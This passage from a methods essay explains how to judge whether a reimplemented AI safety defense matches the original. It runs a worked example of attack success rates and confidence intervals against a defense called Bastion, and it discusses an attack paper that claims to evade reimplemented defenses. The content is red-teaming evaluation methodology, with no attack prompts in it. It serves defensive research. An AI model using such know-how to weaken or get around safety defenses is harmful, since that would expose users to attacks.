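Scoring each item on a checklist and reporting the average would be simpler, but the average can hide a low score on one item. *Implementation fidelity of Ethiopia’s Malaria test-and-treat guideline amid a resurgence* averages three scores, for content, coverage and frequency, and counts at least 75 percent as high fidelity, 50 to 74 percent as medium, and anything lower as low. An implementation that scored 30 percent for content and 100 percent for the other two would average 77 percent and count as high.

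Suppose a checklist for Bastion has ten components. Copy A matches nine exactly but leaves out the simulated attacks. Copy B includes all ten but scores only 80 percent on each, perhaps because the team trained it for too few steps on too little data.

| Scoring rule | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90% | 80% |
| Average with half the weight on the simulated attacks | 50% | 80% |
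| All ten scores multiplied together | 0% | 11% |
| A missing essential component settles the matter | Not evidence about Bastion | Estimate how much weaker it is |

The plain average ranks Copy A higher, even though Copy A has had none of the training that makes Bastion a defense. Even with half the weight on the simulated attacks, Copy A would still have medium fidelity on the malaria study's scale. Multiplying the scores catches the omission, but it also makes Copy B look nearly worthless because of several modest shortfalls. The last rule rejects Copy A but doesn't settle how good Copy B is, which has to be measured.

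In Singh's audit, the copy matched the original on 24 of 40 elements, or 60 percent. Correcting the four damaging settings would raise the match only to 70 percent, yet with those corrections the final training loss was 36 times lower. No one could have predicted that large an improvement from a 10-point rise in the average.

Other fields already use rules like the last one. AMSTAR 2, a checklist for judging reviews of medical evidence, has 16 items, seven of them critical. *Critical Appraisal of Systematic Reviews Assessing Gut Microbiota* explains that the checklist is not meant to produce a total score, and that a single critical flaw lowers a review's rating to "low" however well it does on the other items. Eigner and colleagues similarly use the worst applicable verdict as the final one.

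Ginsburg and colleagues made the same kind of distinction in the nursing homes. Their program depended partly on teams learning from each other at workshops. A team that attended a workshop and found no other team there got a zero for that component. When the video link failed and teams joined by telephone, they got full marks because they could still talk to each other. Ginsburg and colleagues also scored the core components separately, since each score measured something different.

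They do see a use for a single score. A trial with few sites cannot include many separate fidelity measures in its statistical analysis, and their own overall rating of how well teams implemented the program predicted how much the teams improved. But that analysis compared many teams. A typical defense study has only one copy of each baseline, so it cannot correlate average fidelity scores with results across copies. A survey of a hundred reimplementations might have a better reason to use a single score.

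Separate scores also make component analysis possible. *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System*, a study of a parenting program, points out that without this analysis, people who deliver programs often have to rely on theory to decide which components are essential.

The main risk of the stricter rule is that the list is wrong. A list drawn from the PPO paper, for instance, would have left out most of the extras. A wrong entry can also disqualify a good copy. When it's unclear whether a component belongs on the list, the team can add it to the copy and repeat the test, which is usually easier than arguing about it.

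### A worked case

Suppose the team that rebuilt Bastion for Model B also invented a new defense. It tests each defense on a separate set of 100 harmful requests. Attacks succeed 12 percent of the time against the new defense and 30 percent against the copy of Bastion. Both defended models refuse about 5 percent of harmless requests, so a general tendency to refuse does not explain the difference.

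The team wants to claim that the new defense protects Model B better than Bastion would. The original is the method in Bastion's released code. Its essential components are the simulated attacks, a loss term that preserves refusals, and early stopping, and the copy has all three. The team then records the deviations.

| Dimension | What the team found | How much weaker the copy might be |
|---|---|---|
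| Adherence | The team rewrote one loss term and did not compare it with the original code | 0 to 4 points |
| Dosage | The copy trained on half as many examples | 0 to 6 points |
| Receipt | The copy resists the attacks it trained on | No further loss |
| Quality of delivery | The team tried 5 configurations of Bastion and 20 of the new defense | 0 to 5 points |
| Differentiation | Both defenses started from the same chat model | No further loss |

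In the worst case, the copy is 4 + 6 + 5 = 15 points weaker than the original would be under the same test. The ranges are judgments, and adding their maximums assumes that the deviations do not make each other worse, but all three are unlikely to be at their maximum together.

The observed advantage of the new defense is 30 − 12 = 18 points. Its standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100) ≈ 0.056,

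or 5.6 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 times that far in each direction, which is 11 points, so it runs from about 7 to 29. The new defense clearly beats the copy.

If the copy is 15 points too weak, attacks would succeed against the original only 15 percent of the time. The new defense's advantage over the original would then be 3 points, with an interval from about −8 to 14, so it might be slightly better than Bastion or somewhat worse. The result therefore supports a claim about this copy only, and the table should list the baseline as "Bastion-R (our code; half the training data)".

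A larger test would not be enough to support the claim. With 1,000 requests per defense and the same success rates, the worst-case interval would still run from about −0.5 to 6.5 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the copy, so the team should focus on that.

The first interval also shows how much checking the claim needs. Its lower end is 7 points, so the claim holds if the shortfall is less than about 7 points. The team has to reduce the largest plausible shortfall from 15 points to less than 7, which doesn't require proving that its copy is perfect.

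To do this, the team runs a control on Model A, the base model Bastion originally used. It trains its copy of Bastion on Model A with the same code, reduced data and search over five configurations. It then attacks this copy and Bastion's released weights with 5,000 requests each. Attacks succeed 20.4 percent of the time against the copy and 20.0 percent against the released weights. The 95 percent interval for the difference extends to about 2 points, so the team can now treat 2 points as the largest plausible shortfall.

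Subtracting 2 points from the observed advantage leaves 16, with an interval from about 5 to 27. The claim still holds, and the result now supports it for the original defense. Allowing for any shortfall between 0 and 2 points, the team can report that the new defense beats Bastion on Model B by 5 to 29 points. If the copy were stronger than the original, the true advantage would be larger than observed, so the new defense would still be better.

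Like any test of agreement, the control needs a large sample, and the claim determines how large a difference is acceptable. With only 100 requests per model, even identical scores would not have ruled out a shortfall of 11 points, which is too large for the claim to hold.

The control also measures the copy's shortfall on Model A, while the claim is about Model B, so the team has to assume that the shortfall is about the same on both models. It can partly test this assumption by checking whether the copy resists its own training attacks equally well on both. If the copy does much worse on Model B, either the method or the copy could be the cause, and the team should keep the copy-only verdict.

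### When the claim is that the original fails

Suppose the same team wants to use the 30 percent result to claim that Bastion fails a safety requirement, which allows attacks to succeed no more than 20 percent of the time on Model B. The 95 percent interval for the copy runs from about 21 to 39 percent, so the copy fails. But the copy may fall short of the original by 15 points, so the original's rate could be as low as 6 percent, and the result again supports a claim only about the copy.

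After the control run, the interval for the original could start as low as 19 percent, just below the limit. The team therefore still can't claim that Bastion fails, even though the same control was enough to show that the new defense beats it. A larger test would help. With 300 requests and the same success rate, the interval would start at about 23 percent after the team subtracts the 2 points.

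When a paper claims that an attack evades a reimplemented defense, the check should show that the reimplementation is not weaker than the original. *ComplicitSplat (2025)* presents an attack that hides misleading patterns in 3D scenes and reports that it evades several defenses. To show that its reimplementations were strong enough, it compares them with the figures in the original papers. Its copy of one defense, DefenseSplat, filtered out at least as much as the original had in comparable runs, which is good evidence that the copy was not too weak.

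The check on another defense, DEGauss, is less convincing. *ComplicitSplat* describes the copy as no stronger than the original and concludes that a weakened defense does not explain the attack's success. But a copy that is no stronger could still be weaker, and claiming that DEGauss fails requires evidence that the copy is not weaker. On the scene where the copy differed most from the original, it favored preserving the scene over the defense's purpose of disrupting unwanted edits.

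A team can skip most of this work if the defense's developers released weights for the base model in question, as TAR's did, but it still has to check its attack and scoring.

### What an audit costs and where to start

A full audit can take a lot of work. Ginsburg and colleagues describe rigorous fidelity assessment as a "study within a study", and Zhang and colleagues had to collect 76 sets of results again after their audit. In the worked case, the control requires training Bastion on a second model, including the configuration search, and then running 10,000 attacks.

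Many useful checks require far fewer resources. Singh trained four models on rented hardware for about six dollars each and ran every evaluation on a laptop. Two checks of their data, one of which counted duplicated text, changed Rabby and Auer's conclusions. Together the checks took less than a minute, while the experiments they had to reinterpret had used 4.6 hours of GPU time. These were small models, and attacks on a large language model would require more computing, but reading code and inspecting data take about as much effort at any scale.

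A small team should first run the original's released weights through its own test, because this needs no training and can reveal a faulty test. When Singh did this, the original LeWorldModel reached 84 percent of its goals under the settings in the released code and 14 percent under those in the paper's appendix. Someone who used only the appendix settings could have wrongly concluded that a correct reimplementation was faulty. If there are no released weights, the team can check the undefended base model's score instead.

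The team next compares the essential components with the source code and checks that the defense had its immediate effect. Minor items can wait. Ginsburg and colleagues began with a detailed checklist of how the workshops were delivered. After finding that nearly everything went to plan, they shortened the checklist to the most critical items so that they could study what participants did afterward.

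The team can then work out how far the reimplementation could underperform the original without overturning its claim, and stop checking once the unresolved differences could account for only a smaller shortfall. If the new defense leads by 40 points, with an interval from 30 to 50, a rough audit may be enough. If it leads by 5 points, even a careful audit may not show whether the claim holds, and the team should consider whether it needs a claim about the original. It could instead report the result as a comparison with "our reimplementation", which requires no further experiments.
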